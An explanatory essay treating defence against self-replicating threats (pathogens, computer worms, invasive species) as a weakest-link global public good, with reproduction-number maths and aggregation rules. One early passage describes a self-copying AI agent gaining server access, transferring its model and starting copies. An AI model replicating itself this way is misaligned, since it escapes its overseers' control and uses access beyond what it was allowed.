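# Defence against self-replicating threats as a weakest-link global public good

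## What does it mean to call a defence a weakest-link public good?

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce for others. National defence is the textbook example. An army that deters an invasion protects every resident, including those who pay no tax, and the birth of another child leaves nobody less protected. A public good is global if it reaches all countries. Scott Barrett, then an economist at Johns Hopkins University, counts the eradication of smallpox among the great successes in providing such goods in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Eradication saved lives in poor countries and allowed rich countries, which had been free of smallpox for years, to stop vaccinating.

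People tend to supply too little of such goods because they can benefit without paying, which economists call free riding. A state can counter this at home with taxes and conscription. No world government has those powers, so the supply of a global public good depends on what each country chooses to contribute.

A replicating threat is a harmful agent that makes working copies of itself in the hosts it reaches. For example, when a child with measles coughs, the virus multiplies in anyone who breathes it in and has no immunity. Computer worms spread between machines in the same way. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread between Windows computers without anyone opening a file, through a flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier. The newest candidate is a self-copying AI agent, a program built around a language model that can operate a computer without supervision. Such an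 agent would gain access to a server, transfer the model and its controlling program there, and start the copy, which could then repeat the process.

A self-replicating threat turns each host into a source of further infections, whereas damage from a chemical spill at one site does not increase the danger at another. A defence can therefore succeed by stopping onward spread, even if it cannot prevent every infection. Countries usually decide their own level of defence, though on the internet the decision may belong to a network operator or a registry, the body that administers a set of domain names. Here, "jurisdiction" means any territory or organisation that decides its own level of defence.

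### How much protection stops the spread

A replicating threat spreads if its reproduction number, R, is above one and dies out if R is below one. R is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes, and R0 is its value when no host has any protection. Early growth is exponential, with each generation of infections on average R0 times as large as the one before, until unprotected hosts begin to run short (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021, *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*). With an R0 of 3, one case leads on average to 3 cases in the first generation, 9 in the second and 243 in the fifth.

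R0 depends on how people live and whom they meet, as well as on the pathogen. Masterson, Lobel and colleagues (2018), in *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target*, collected the published values for Ebola. Estimates made with a single method for districts of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone during the same West African epidemic ranged from 0.36 to 3.37. On those figures, the virus would have died out without intervention in one district while cases more than tripled with each generation in another. So jurisdictions facing the same threat can have quite different tasks.

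Critical coverage is the share of hosts that must have protection for R to fall below one. *Why the Spectral Radius?*, an introduction to the mathematics of R0, gives the short derivation. Suppose that a share p of the population is immune. Of the contacts through which an infected person would have passed on the disease, only the share 1 − p now leads to an infection, so

R = R0 × (1 − p).

Setting R to one and solving for p gives

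critical coverage = 1 − 1/R0.

If R0 is 3 and nobody is immune, each case infects three people. If two in every three people are immune, two of those infections fail and each case causes only one more. Critical coverage is therefore 1 − 1/3, or about 67%, which is roughly the figure Vegvari and colleagues give for COVID-19. According to *Why the Spectral Radius?*, some strains of seasonal influenza need only about 50%, and measles needs more than 95%.

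Vaccines fail in some people, so the share to vaccinate is higher than the share that must be immune. Masterson and colleagues divide the share that must be immune by the vaccine's effectiveness. At an R0 of 3 and an effectiveness of 90%, the share to vaccinate rises from 67% to 74%. The simple formula also assumes that immunity lasts, vaccination is evenly spread and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. These assumptions never hold exactly, and the error can be large. Vegvari and colleagues cite a toy model of COVID-19 in which differences in age and social contact lowered the threshold to 43%.

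Under the herd immunity formula, an outbreak with an R0 of 3 dies out even if a third of the population is unprotected, so one unvaccinated person does not defeat the defence. Within one well-mixed population, the outcome depends on the total number of immune people. The weakest-link idea must therefore be a claim about jurisdictions, and it needs an argument for why countries' contributions would combine differently from those of the people inside them.

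### The island of Anarchia

In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer, of the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned economists' long-held assumption that separate contributions to a public good simply add up. He used a story about an island called Anarchia. *flooding and weak link game* (2012) retells it with four people living on a circular island that is prone to flooding. Each owns part of the land and decides how high a dyke to build along it. The island stays dry if all four build high, but if one of them builds low, the sea comes in there and floods everybody, and the extra height of the other three dykes is wasted.

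What the story isolates is the aggregation rule, the rule by which separate contributions combine into the amount of the good that everyone gets. Write x1, x2 and so on up to xn for the contributions of n parties, and X for the amount that all of them enjoy. Hirshleifer compared three rules:

- Summation: X = x1 + x2 + … + xn
- Weakest-link: X = min(x1, x2, …, xn)
- Best-shot: X = max(x1, x2, …, xn)

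Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley, applied the three rules to the reliability of computer systems. *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a walled city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the combined work of its builders. If the wall varies in height, its lowest point determines whether the city holds. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the city's safety depends on the best builder's effort. Varian adds that many systems mix these cases.

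Suppose five jurisdictions defend themselves at levels 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2. The table shows how much defence all five share under each rule, and how that amount changes when one jurisdiction adds one unit.

| Rule | Now | Strongest goes from 9 to 10 | Weakest goes from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 34 | 35 | 35 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Under summation, an extra unit adds the same protection whoever supplies it, so it makes sense to supply it wherever it costs least. Under best-shot, the weakest jurisdiction would have to climb from 2 to 10 before its effort changed anything. Under weakest-link, a unit spent in the weakest jurisdiction raises the protection of all five, while the other four gain nothing by spending more on their own defence. This holds until the weakest reaches 7, the level of the next weakest, after which the two have to rise together.

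Intermediate rules also exist. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. A weight of one on every contribution produces the sum, while a weight of one on the smallest and zero on the rest produces the minimum. Weights that fall off more gradually produce the softer form that economists call weaker-link. The choice of rule also affects how people behave. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot.

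### A hole in the dyke story

Michael Brooks, of the University of Tasmania, thinks Anarchia is a bad example of the weakest-link rule. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, he points out that nothing in the story stops a worried resident from building a dyke all the way round his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour.

He works through the point using a square island that two residents, A and B, divide down the middle. Each has a coastline equal to two sides of the square, and the boundary between them is as long as one side. A can therefore make himself entirely safe by building a dyke along the boundary as well as his coast, which costs 50% more than building along the coast alone. B's dyke then no longer matters to him. If A goes first, B can shelter behind A's inner dyke and need only build along his own coast. Together they build five lengths of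 dyke, while a joint scheme would need four. The joint scheme may still be the better choice, but part of its advantage is its lower cost, and each resident can protect himself without the other.

This seems right, and it matters beyond the island. A good depends on the smallest contribution only to the extent that those who share it cannot protect themselves separately at a bearable cost. Countries can protect themselves this way to some extent against infectious disease. Barrett notes in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods that all the rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home before the global eradication campaign began. Vaccination protected them as an inner dyke would, but they had to keep paying for it as long as the disease survived anywhere else.

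### From residents to states

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the three rules to relations between states. He calls best-shot "single best effort", the minimum "weakest link" and the sum "aggregate effort". A short commentary from the same period, Resources' *why we need to focus on global public goods*, gives an example of each.

His best-shot case is an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful mission to deflect it would save every country, and the stakes are so high that a single country would have enough reason to pay for the whole mission. His summation case is climate change, which depends on the world's total emissions. At the time of writing, neither the United States nor China was responsible for more than a quarter of the problem, so neither could solve it alone.

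Smallpox is the weakest-link case. The last endemic infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. Barrett argues that smallpox would still be with us if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, whatever every other country had achieved. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the campaign could have succeeded there afterwards.

Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* under the same title, contrasts polio eradication with climate policy. Monaco and Montenegro can stay out of an effort to cut emissions without noticeably harming it, but even the smallest country can keep polio alive. If failed states are the weak links, every other country has a reason to help them, but each also has a reason to leave the work to others, and Anomaly complains that Barrett passes over this second problem.

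Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, still treat the aggregation rule as one of four properties that shape the prospects of a global public good, along with the two that define a public good and the range over which the benefit spreads. Researchers agree less about which rule fits which good. In his 2006 chapter, Barrett classed defence against bioterrorism as weakest-link, arguing that a pathogen released in any country would endanger all the others. He classed the containment of drug resistance the same way, because resistant strains spread from one country to the rest. But Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, list dyke building itself, along with the control of computer viruses, among goods that follow less strict rules than the pure minimum or maximum.

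Suppose the five jurisdictions' levels represent tenths of the population with immunity, so that coverage is 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 20%, and that R0 is 3. If the five populations are of equal size and mix as freely as a single one, defence is a summation good, because the outcome depends on average coverage. The average is 68%, just above the critical 67%, so R is 0.96 and the disease dies out everywhere, including in the fifth jurisdiction.

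Now suppose that people mix almost entirely at home. R is between 0.3 and 0.9 in the first four jurisdictions and 2.4 in the fifth, where the disease keeps circulating. The first four can limit it to short chains of infection from imported cases, but only while they keep vaccinating, and none of the five can achieve eradication. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* states without qualification that a disease can be eradicated only if every country eliminates it. The general claim to test is that the world is only as safe from replicating threats, including pathogens, computer worms and self-copying AI agents, as its least defended jurisdiction.

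## Why can one poorly defended jurisdiction undo the work of the others?

A poorly defended jurisdiction can endanger the rest because a threat can start there, survive there after everyone else has got rid of it, and spread from there to places free of it. Jurisdictions' defences combine differently in each case, and only survival comes close to a strict minimum rule, under which the weakest defence sets the level of protection for all.

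### One release is enough

A replicating threat can spread from a single successful start, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory or passing from animals to people, or somebody releasing a worm on the internet. After that, it no longer matters how many other jurisdictions prevented a release of their own.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 194 jurisdictions each run a 0.01% chance of a release in any year and that one more runs a chance of 20%. If the releases are independent of one another, the world's chance of getting through the year without any is

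0.9999^194 × 0.8 ≈ 0.785,

so the chance of at least one release is about 21.5%. If the 194 careful jurisdictions made themselves perfectly safe, at whatever cost, they would lower that figure only to 20%. Halving the risk in the careless one would lower it to about 11.7%. Over ten years at constant rates, the chance of at least one release is 91%. It falls to 89% with perfect safety in the 194, and to 71% if the careless jurisdiction halves its risk.

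The hazards here very nearly add, although the result looks like the weakest-link rule. The 194 jurisdictions contribute about 1.9 percentage points and the careless one contributes 20. The total is slightly below the sum because two releases sometimes fall in the same year. The careless jurisdiction dominates because its risk is 2,000 times that of any other. If each of the 194 had a risk of 0.115% instead, together they would be as dangerous as the careless one, and the world's chance of a release would be 36%. Making either the 194 or the careless one perfectly safe would then lower that chance to 20%. Under a strict minimum rule, the efforts of the 194 would make no difference at either level of risk.

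Money spent on preventing releases will often remove the most risk per dollar in the worst-defended jurisdiction, because the cheap precautions are probably still missing there, but it could remove more elsewhere.

A high risk of release does not always go with poverty or a weak health service. Smallpox twice escaped from laboratories in Birmingham, in a country that had already eliminated the disease. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, compare the two outbreaks. In 1966 nobody recognised the virus until about the 45th case, because Britain no longer had smallpox, and by then an epidemic was under way. They estimate that after about nine infections, the chance of the outbreak dying out by luck was already below 0.1%. In 1978, the year after the last endemic case in Somalia, doctors quickly isolated the first patient and the only person that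 patient had infected, and the outbreak ended there. A country whose laboratories store a pathogen can therefore be the most likely place for a release and also one of the better places to stop it.

### Where the threat survives

Preventing releases does nothing about a disease that already circulates everywhere. Barrett considers such a disease in *Global Disease Eradication*. For simplicity, he gives it the same R0 in every country and assumes a vaccine that always works. A country eliminates the disease once its coverage reaches the critical level, so the world eradicates it only if

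min(p1, p2, …, pN) ≥ 1 − 1/R0,

where p1 to pN are the shares of the population with immunity in each of the N countries. This is the weakest-link rule with a threshold: raising the lowest coverage does not achieve eradication until it reaches the critical level.

A disease with an R0 of 3 has a critical coverage of about 67%. In country A, 90% of people are immune, so R is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the disease dies out. In country B, 40% are immune, so R is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and the disease persists.

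B's figure decides the outcome, as a few generations of cases show. If each country starts with 100 cases and nobody travels between them, the next generation has 30 cases in A and 180 in B, and the one after that has 9 and 324. By the fifth generation A probably has no cases left and B has about 1,900, if it has not begun to run short of unprotected people. The average case infected 1.05 others in the first generation, but that average soon stops mattering because nearly all the remaining cases are in B, where defence is poorer and each case infects 1.8 others.

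Full mixing prevents this, because many of the contacts of a case from B would be with people from A, nine out of ten of whom are immune. As with the five jurisdictions that mixed freely, the outcome would depend on average coverage. With equal populations the average is 65%, just short of the critical level, so the disease would barely persist, at an R of 1.05. If B had only a tenth of the combined population, the average would be 85%, R would be 0.45 and the disease would disappear from both countries.

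The real world lies between these extremes, so it matters how much mixing a small B would need. Suppose B has a tenth of the combined population, and everyone makes some share of their contacts at random across that population and the rest within their own jurisdiction.

| Share of contacts made across both countries | R for the two countries together |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 |
| 10% | 1.64 |
| 25% | 1.40 |
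| 50% | 1.01 |
| 100% | 0.45 |

The disease dies out only if slightly more than half of all contacts are made without regard to the border. Residents of most countries make far fewer than half of their contacts this way, so for them the minimum rule is a good approximation to what eradication requires. Two neighbourhoods of one city might be much closer to the bottom of the table.

Gao and Dong (2019), in *Fast Diffusion Inhibits Disease Outbreaks*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, infected people move between any number of places, each with its own rates of transmission and recovery. The model assumes that people who recover can catch the disease again, which fits some infections better than others. With no movement, the overall R equals the highest local R. As movement increases, the overall R falls, steeply at first and then more slowly, towards the ratio of the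 average transmission rate to the average recovery rate. Both averages give more weight to places where more of the infected people end up. If that ratio is below one, the disease dies out everywhere once movement exceeds a certain rate. If it is one or higher, no amount of movement will end the disease.

A well-defended country that opens its border a little may import more cases, although enough mixing can end the infection altogether. *Mixing and diffusion in a two-type population* examines a resistant group and a sensitive one. More mixing can only lower the level of infection in the sensitive group. If the resistant group is resistant enough, its infection level rises with mixing at first and falls only when mixing increases further.

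The minimum rule also needs a qualification for small populations. A disease uses up its supply of unprotected people, and it persists only if births replace them fast enough. Barrett cites a finding that measles stays endemic only in countries of at least half a million people. Hartfield and Alizon report that the population needed to maintain an epidemic is usually estimated in the hundreds of thousands. If the same holds for polio, Anomaly's remark that even the smallest country can keep it alive looks too strong. Monaco, with around 40,000 residents, could hardly be a lasting reservoir by itself, though it could be part of one if the surrounding region were also poorly protected.

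Populations can also be separate within a single country. People who refuse vaccines often live near one another and send their children to the same schools, so a country can reach critical coverage on average and still contain a community in which R is above one. *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination* shows that this clustering raises R above the value implied by average coverage, and matters most in countries close to the 95% target for measles. Where national coverage is 90% or less, raising it everywhere probably does more good than searching for clusters. Barrett's condition uses national figures, which can hide the real weak link in a country near the threshold.

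### How it comes back

A disease that survives in one country can return to others that have eliminated it. Barrett mentions that smallpox came back to Botswana from South Africa, and polio has spread in the same way from its last reservoirs. How far an imported case spreads depends on the reproduction number (R) in the country where it arrives.

If R is below one, the import starts a chain that dies out. The first case leads on average to R more cases, those lead to R² more, and so on, so the average total, including the import itself, is

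1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009) use this formula in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* for animal infections that spread poorly among humans. The formula gives an average of 2 cases for each imported case if R is 0.5, and 10 if R is 0.9. In country A, where R is 0.3, the average is only 1.4.

Measles in the United States behaved much like this for years. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* cites an R of 0.52 for 2001 to 2011, which means about two cases for each import. It estimates an R of 0.69 for a later outbreak that began at Disneyland in California, in which 40 early cases led to 91 more before transmission stopped. Forty separate chains at that value should produce about 129 cases, close to the actual 131, but this is not an independent test because the estimate comes from the same outbreak.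 The difference between 0.52 and 0.69 was not statistically significant. An alternative estimate, which allowed more transmission in the first generation outside the park, did not rule out that R had briefly been above one.

If R is above one, an import may still die out by luck, but it may also start an epidemic. Hartfield and Alizon's simplest formula assumes that every infected person passes on the disease at the same constant rate until recovery and that unprotected people are plentiful. The next event for a single case is then either a new infection, with probability R/(1 + R), or recovery, with probability 1/(1 + R). Let q be the chance that the chain from one case dies out. If recovery comes first, the chain is over. If a new infection comes first, there are two cases and both of their chains have to die out, which has probability q². So

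q = 1/(1 + R) + q² × R/(1 + R).

When R is above one, the chain from a single import dies out with probability q = 1/R and takes off with probability 1 − 1/R. The country escapes only if every chain dies out, so the chance that at least one of I independent imports takes off is 1 − (1/R)^I. With an R of 1.8, as in B, that chance is about 44% for one import and about 95% for five.

For a disease with an R0 of 3, these formulas give the following results at different levels of immunity.

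| Share immune | R | Average cases per import | One import takes off | At least one of five takes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 1.2 | no fixed limit | 17% | 60% |
| 40% | 1.8 | no fixed limit | 44% | 95% |

Losing ten percentage points from the share of people protected does little harm when that share is high and much more when it is lower. Falling from 90% to 80% adds about one case per import. Falling from 80% to 70% quadruples the cases per import, and at 60% an import can start an epidemic that ends only when people change their behaviour, the authorities intervene or too few unprotected people remain to sustain it.

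The assumption of equal transmission rates matters because in many diseases a few people cause most of the infections. Epidemiologists describe this variation with a dispersion parameter, k. The simple formula corresponds to a k of one, and lower values mean that more cases infect nobody while a few infect many. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics*, a study of COVID-19, gives an equation for the chance of extinction at any k. If k is 0.16, the value that Hartfield and Alizon cite for SARS, and R is again 1.8, the chance that one imported case starts a sustained outbreak is only about 14%, and the chance that at least one of five does is 53%.

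Some diseases spread more evenly. For the 2022 mpox outbreak, *The risk of mpox importation and subsequent outbreak potential in Chinese mainland* uses an R0 of 1.8 and a k of 0.88 for a high-risk population. With those values, the equation gives a 42% chance of an outbreak from a single import and over 90% from five, close to the simple result.

Superspreading therefore protects a poorly defended country fairly well against an occasional import, but badly against a steady flow. Even at a k of 0.16, about 20 imports are enough for a 95% chance that at least one starts a sustained outbreak, and imports will continue as long as the reservoir exists. A country can reduce their number by restricting travel, but if its own R is above one, this mostly just delays the outbreak.

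Starting an epidemic also takes far fewer people than sustaining one. Under the simple formula with an R of 1.8, if eight people are infected at once, the disease has less than a 1% chance of dying out by luck. A small, poorly vaccinated country may therefore be unable to sustain a disease for years but still suffer repeated epidemics from a reservoir elsewhere.

### When the others lose what they paid for

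B has prevented eradication for every country, but A still has its own protection. The disease cannot establish itself in A while R there is 0.3, and each import causes fewer than two cases. B therefore undoes A's work only if one of three things happens: A's own defences leave R above one, the disease changes in the reservoir so that those defences stop working, or guarding against the disease forever costs more than A can or will pay.

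Measles in the Americas is a current example of inadequate defences at home. In November 2025, the Pan American Health Organization announced that measles had circulated in Canada for at least 12 months (PAHO, 2025). Canada therefore lost its measles-free status, and so did the region as a whole, although every other country kept its own. Regional status follows the weakest-link rule by definition, so its loss is not by itself evidence that Canada had made its neighbours less safe.

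A year later, PAHO (2026) announced that Bolivia, Mexico and the United States had lost their status too. According to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026), PAHO's commission found that the same lineage of the virus had circulated continuously for at least 12 months in each country.

Imported cases set off most of the outbreaks in the region, but they arrived in populations where too few people were vaccinated. According to PAHO, average coverage with the second vaccine dose was 79% in 2024, and only a fifth of countries had reached the 95% needed to prevent outbreaks.

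Michaud (2026) reports in *Measles Elimination Status* that 92.4% of children entering kindergarten in the United States in 2025 had both doses of measles vaccine, down from 94.7% in 2011. Coverage ranged from 75.2% in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia. Michaud gives an R0 of 12 to 18 for measles and an effectiveness of 97% for two doses. If a whole population had the national kindergarten coverage, R, the average number of people each case infects, would be between 1.2 and 1.9. It would be between 3.2 and 4.9 at Idaho's level and between 0.5 and 0.7 at West Virginia's. This calculation is crude, because kindergarten classes are not the whole population and many adults have immunity from other sources, but the difference between the states is large enough to remain even if the estimates are off by a good deal.

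From 2001 to 2011, half of the country's outbreaks involved six cases or fewer. Between January 2025 and mid-November 2026, the states reported 5,412 cases. Foreign reservoirs were a source of infection throughout both periods, so it would be wrong to blame this on a weak link abroad. The change seems to have been in protection at home. Michaud also points to cuts in public health funding and staff, which made outbreaks harder to contain.

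A country with good coverage can still lose its protection if the pathogen changes. Arinaminpathy and McLean modelled a related process, in which an animal pathogen repeatedly enters the human population and has to acquire several mutations before it can spread there. In one version, the mutations help only in combination. A sample run of that version had 6,173 introductions before an adapted strain took hold, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks had more than two cases, so there was almost no warning. In the other version, an intermediate strain had a reproduction number of 0.9, and large clusters of cases appeared before the final mutation.

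Their model concerns a change of host species, but a population with immunity poses a similar problem for a pathogen, and a reservoir gives it the same repeated chances to adapt. The chance of a successful variant depends on the total number of infections, so a large reservoir is more dangerous than a small one with the same coverage. Countries that hold R just below one add to the danger, since each imported case there leads to several more infections in which the pathogen can change.

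The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus is a documented case of escape. Scientists in southern Africa reported it in November 2021, and it then infected large numbers of people who had immunity from vaccination or from earlier variants. Protection against severe illness held up much better, so countries that had vaccinated widely lost only part of the benefit. Omicron is good evidence that a variant can get past existing defences around the world within weeks. It does not show that a poorly vaccinated country produced the variant, because nobody has established where it evolved.

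Even if the pathogen never changes, A has to keep paying, as the rich countries did for smallpox vaccination until eradication. The present value of a fixed annual cost that never ends is that cost divided by the discount rate, so at a rate of 3%, vaccinating for ever costs as much as paying for 33 years of vaccination today. Barrett quotes Hinman's view that eradication may be a good investment where elimination is not, "because of the extremely high cost of maintaining zero incidence". Barrett's model of identical countries indeed has no equilibrium in which only some countries eliminate the disease.

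Vaccination harms some healthy people. Barrett notes that for every million people given the smallpox vaccine, a few die and many others have severe reactions. A country that has been free of a disease for decades may find it hard to keep asking parents to accept even a small risk. If it stops vaccinating, children without immunity gradually replace adults who have it. Once A's coverage falls from 90% to 60%, R is 1.2, and each case that arrives from B has about a one in six chance of starting an epidemic.

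## Which parts of the defence depend on the weakest member, and which do not?

Eradication depends on the worst-protected country, but several tasks come before it: preventing releases, detecting those that occur, containing them where they start, developing a vaccine or software patch, and getting it to the hosts that need it. The way countries' efforts combine, called the aggregation rule, may differ at each stage. Sandler and Arce (2002), in *A conceptual framework for understanding global and transnational public goods for health*, sorted health activities partly by this rule and concluded that only some of them need international cooperation.

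Every stage can be tested the same way, by asking whether more effort from all the other jurisdictions still helps if the weakest does no more than before. Under a strict weakest-link rule, it does not.

| Stage | Pathogens | Computer worms |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing release | Yes. Each laboratory that becomes safer removes its own share of the risk. | Yes, a little. Police can deter some authors, but others can release a worm from anywhere with an internet connection. |
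| Detecting it | Partly. Other countries can recognise the disease in travellers, but only after it has left the source. | Yes. A worm that tries addresses at random soon reaches somebody who is watching for it, and one captured copy is enough to analyse. |
| Containing it at the source | It depends where the outbreak starts. Better preparation elsewhere is no help if that is the weakest country. | Hardly. The worm has usually crossed borders before anyone can react. |
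| Inventing a remedy | Yes. One good vaccine can serve every country. | Yes. One patch can fix every copy of a program, though often only the program's maker can issue it. |
| Deploying it | Yes, up to a threshold. Countries that vaccinate more protect themselves and export fewer cases, but gain little more once R is well below one. | Yes, up to a threshold. Each patched machine leaves the worm one fewer target, wherever the machine is. |
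| Removing the last copies | No. One reservoir is enough to keep the disease in existence. | No. One infected machine is enough to keep the worm in existence, although patched machines are safe from it. |

The total risk of an accidental release is roughly the sum of each country's risk, so any country that prevents accidents reduces the total, even if the weakest country does nothing. Deliberate release is different because a terrorist who wants a pathogen can go to a country that guards its laboratories badly, and better security elsewhere may only change where he goes. This is the best argument for Barrett's view that defence against bioterrorism is weakest-link, but it assumes that the attacker knows where security is worst and can get there.

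Vigilance abroad helps detect an outbreak, but only late. Suppose one in 100 infected people travels abroad while ill, and foreign doctors recognise half of those cases. On average, about 200 people will have caught the disease by the time anyone abroad notices. Perfect recognition abroad would cut that to 100. If doctors at the source recognised even one case in ten, it would fall to about ten. With an R0 of 3, an outbreak passes ten cases in its second generation, 100 in its fourth and 200 in its fifth.

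Containment depends on the country where the outbreak starts, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to start in any of five countries, whose chances of containing it are 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 20%. The overall chance of containment is the average, 68%, and raising any one country's chance by ten percentage points raises the average by two points. Before the outbreak, containment is therefore a summation good. It would be a weakest-link good only if outbreaks always began in the least prepared country.

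Inventing a remedy is close to a pure best-shot good, though the second-best remedy can also help. Arce and Sandler give the example of polio, for which the Salk and Sabin vaccines both proved useful.

For a worm that picks addresses at random, the whole internet is one population, so its spread depends on the overall share of vulnerable machines that have been patched. To stop a pathogen, each country has to reach critical vaccination coverage by itself.

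### Between the sum and the minimum

Deployment across countries with some travel between them fits neither the sum nor the minimum. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, build on a 1993 proposal by Cornes and use a formula that covers the whole range:

X = (w1·x1^ρ + w2·x2^ρ + … + wn·xn^ρ)^(1/ρ).

As before, the x's are the contributions and X is the amount that everyone enjoys. Each w is a positive weight, and the parameter ρ (rho) determines how much the smaller contributions matter. Suppose that all the weights are 1/n. If ρ is 1, X is the average contribution, which is the summation rule on a different scale. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, X approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises towards infinity, it approaches the largest. Weaker-link goods have a ρ below 1. (The formula does not work at exactly zero, where a related one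 takes over.)

The table applies this to the five jurisdictions with defences of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2.

| ρ | Now | Strongest goes from 9 to 10 | Weakest goes from 2 to 3 | Weakest drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 6.80 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.40 |
| 0.5 | 6.47 | 6.63 | 6.80 | 5.11 |
| −1 | 4.98 | 5.04 | 5.97 | 0 |
| −10 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 3.52 | 0 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

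When ρ is 0.5, an extra unit does about twice as much good in the weakest jurisdiction as in the strongest. At −1 it does about 18 times as much, and at −10 an extra unit in the strongest does almost no good.

The last column determines whether the term "weaker-link" applies. If ρ is negative, a single jurisdiction that does nothing reduces everybody's protection to zero, just as it would under the strict minimum. Arce and Sandler define weaker-link goods as those where one party's effort can still help when the other makes none. This definition fits only values of ρ between 0 and 1. Vaccination in one country saves lives there even if its neighbour vaccinates nobody, so a negative ρ overstates how much deployment depends on the weakest member.

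A softer rule also brings back free riding, because the others' work partly covers for a country that cuts its own. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each contribute nothing, one unit or two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute two units, each gets a benefit of 8 and a net gain of 4. If one cuts back to one unit, its benefit falls to 6.5 but its net gain rises to 4.5. The other then does better by contributing nothing. They end up with one country contributing one unit, for a net gain of 1, while the other contributes nothing and gains 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its own choice alone.

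Cornes and Hartley found that this problem grows with the number of parties, even when the rule is very close to the minimum. Suppose identical parties each divide 100 units of wealth between private spending and defence, and each party's well-being is its private spending multiplied by the shared level of defence. Under the exact minimum rule, they can all contribute 50 in equilibrium. Under a weaker-link rule that approaches the minimum, the only equilibrium contribution approaches 100/(n + 1), which is 33 for two parties, 17 for five and 0.5 for 195. This happens because, when all parties contribute equally, an extra unit from one raises the shared level by only about 1/n of a unit, while that party pays the whole cost.

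### Keeping out invasive species

An invasive species is an organism that does harm outside its native range, usually after people have carried it there. It is a replicating threat because a few individuals can found a population that spreads across a continent. *Biological invasion risks and the public good* treats excluding and controlling such species as a strictly weakest-link public good.

Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, uses the weaker-link rule instead. In her model, two regions with incomplete information about the costs of prevention decide how much to contribute to it. She finds that they invest less than the efficient level, at which neither region could gain without the other losing. Lynch and Lichtenberg, in *Special Issue on Invasive Species*, summarise her result by saying that the regions underinvest unless they have complete information about costs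 and some other factors.

A simpler example with invented figures shows how uncertainty about costs can have this effect. Each of two regions gains 6 if both inspect incoming cargo, 1 if only one does and nothing if neither does. Inspection costs some regions 4 and others 7, and each region knows only its own cost. A region with a cost of 7 never inspects. For a region with a cost of 4, inspecting adds a benefit of 5 if the neighbour also inspects but only 1 if it does not, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the neighbour is at least 75% likely to do the same. If half of all regions have the higher cost, that likelihood is at most 50%, and nobody inspects. Two low-cost neighbours would then each miss a net gain of 2 because neither knew the other's cost. If they shared this information, joint inspection would become worthwhile without either paying the other, but sharing it would not help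 if one of them had a cost of 7.

Burnett's choice of rule seems better than the strict one, at least for prevention. Each shipment that inspectors stop gives the species one less chance to arrive, even if another port is careless. Effort after a species has settled is rarely wasted entirely either, although a neighbour can reduce its value. Atallah, in *Spatial Externalities with Heterogeneous Preferences*, notes that one landowner's decisions can lower others' returns from controlling a species. For example, a farmer benefits less from clearing weeds if seeds keep blowing in from next door.

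The best use of money also changes as an invasion proceeds. Lynch and Lichtenberg report a model by C.S. Kim and colleagues in which money is better spent on prevention before the species arrives. After the species is discovered, money should go to both exclusion and control while the population is small, but control is more efficient once the population is large.

### Most careless people escape harm

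Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, argue that every measure countries take to contain COVID-19 has the incentives of a weakest-link game. They published in August 2020, before any vaccine was widely available, and their description partly fits that period. But New Zealand had stopped local transmission by the middle of that year, while the disease spread through most of the world. Its strict border controls were expensive and the country could not keep them for ever, but they gave its people more protection than people had in the least careful country.

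The label is also common in computer security, where people often say that a system is only as secure as its most easily breached part. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), pointed out that this rule predicts far more harm than most users suffer. They cite a survey in which 90% of people used the same password for more than one account and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date. Yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users lost control of an account in a given year.

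Their explanation starts with a shortage of attackers. About two billion people used the internet at the time, and they could not each have a personal attacker looking for their weakest point. Criminals instead send the same attack to a great many people, and it has to pay on average. An attack on N people makes a profit only if

(1 − s) × (p1·G1 + p2·G2 + … + pN·GN) > C.

Here p1 is the chance that the first person falls for the attack, G1 is what the attacker would gain from that person, s is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the theft, and C is the cost of attacking all N people. Each person's precautions reduce one term in the sum, so the defence is close to a summation good. If enough people take care, the attack would lose money and nobody launches it, which also protects those who took no care.

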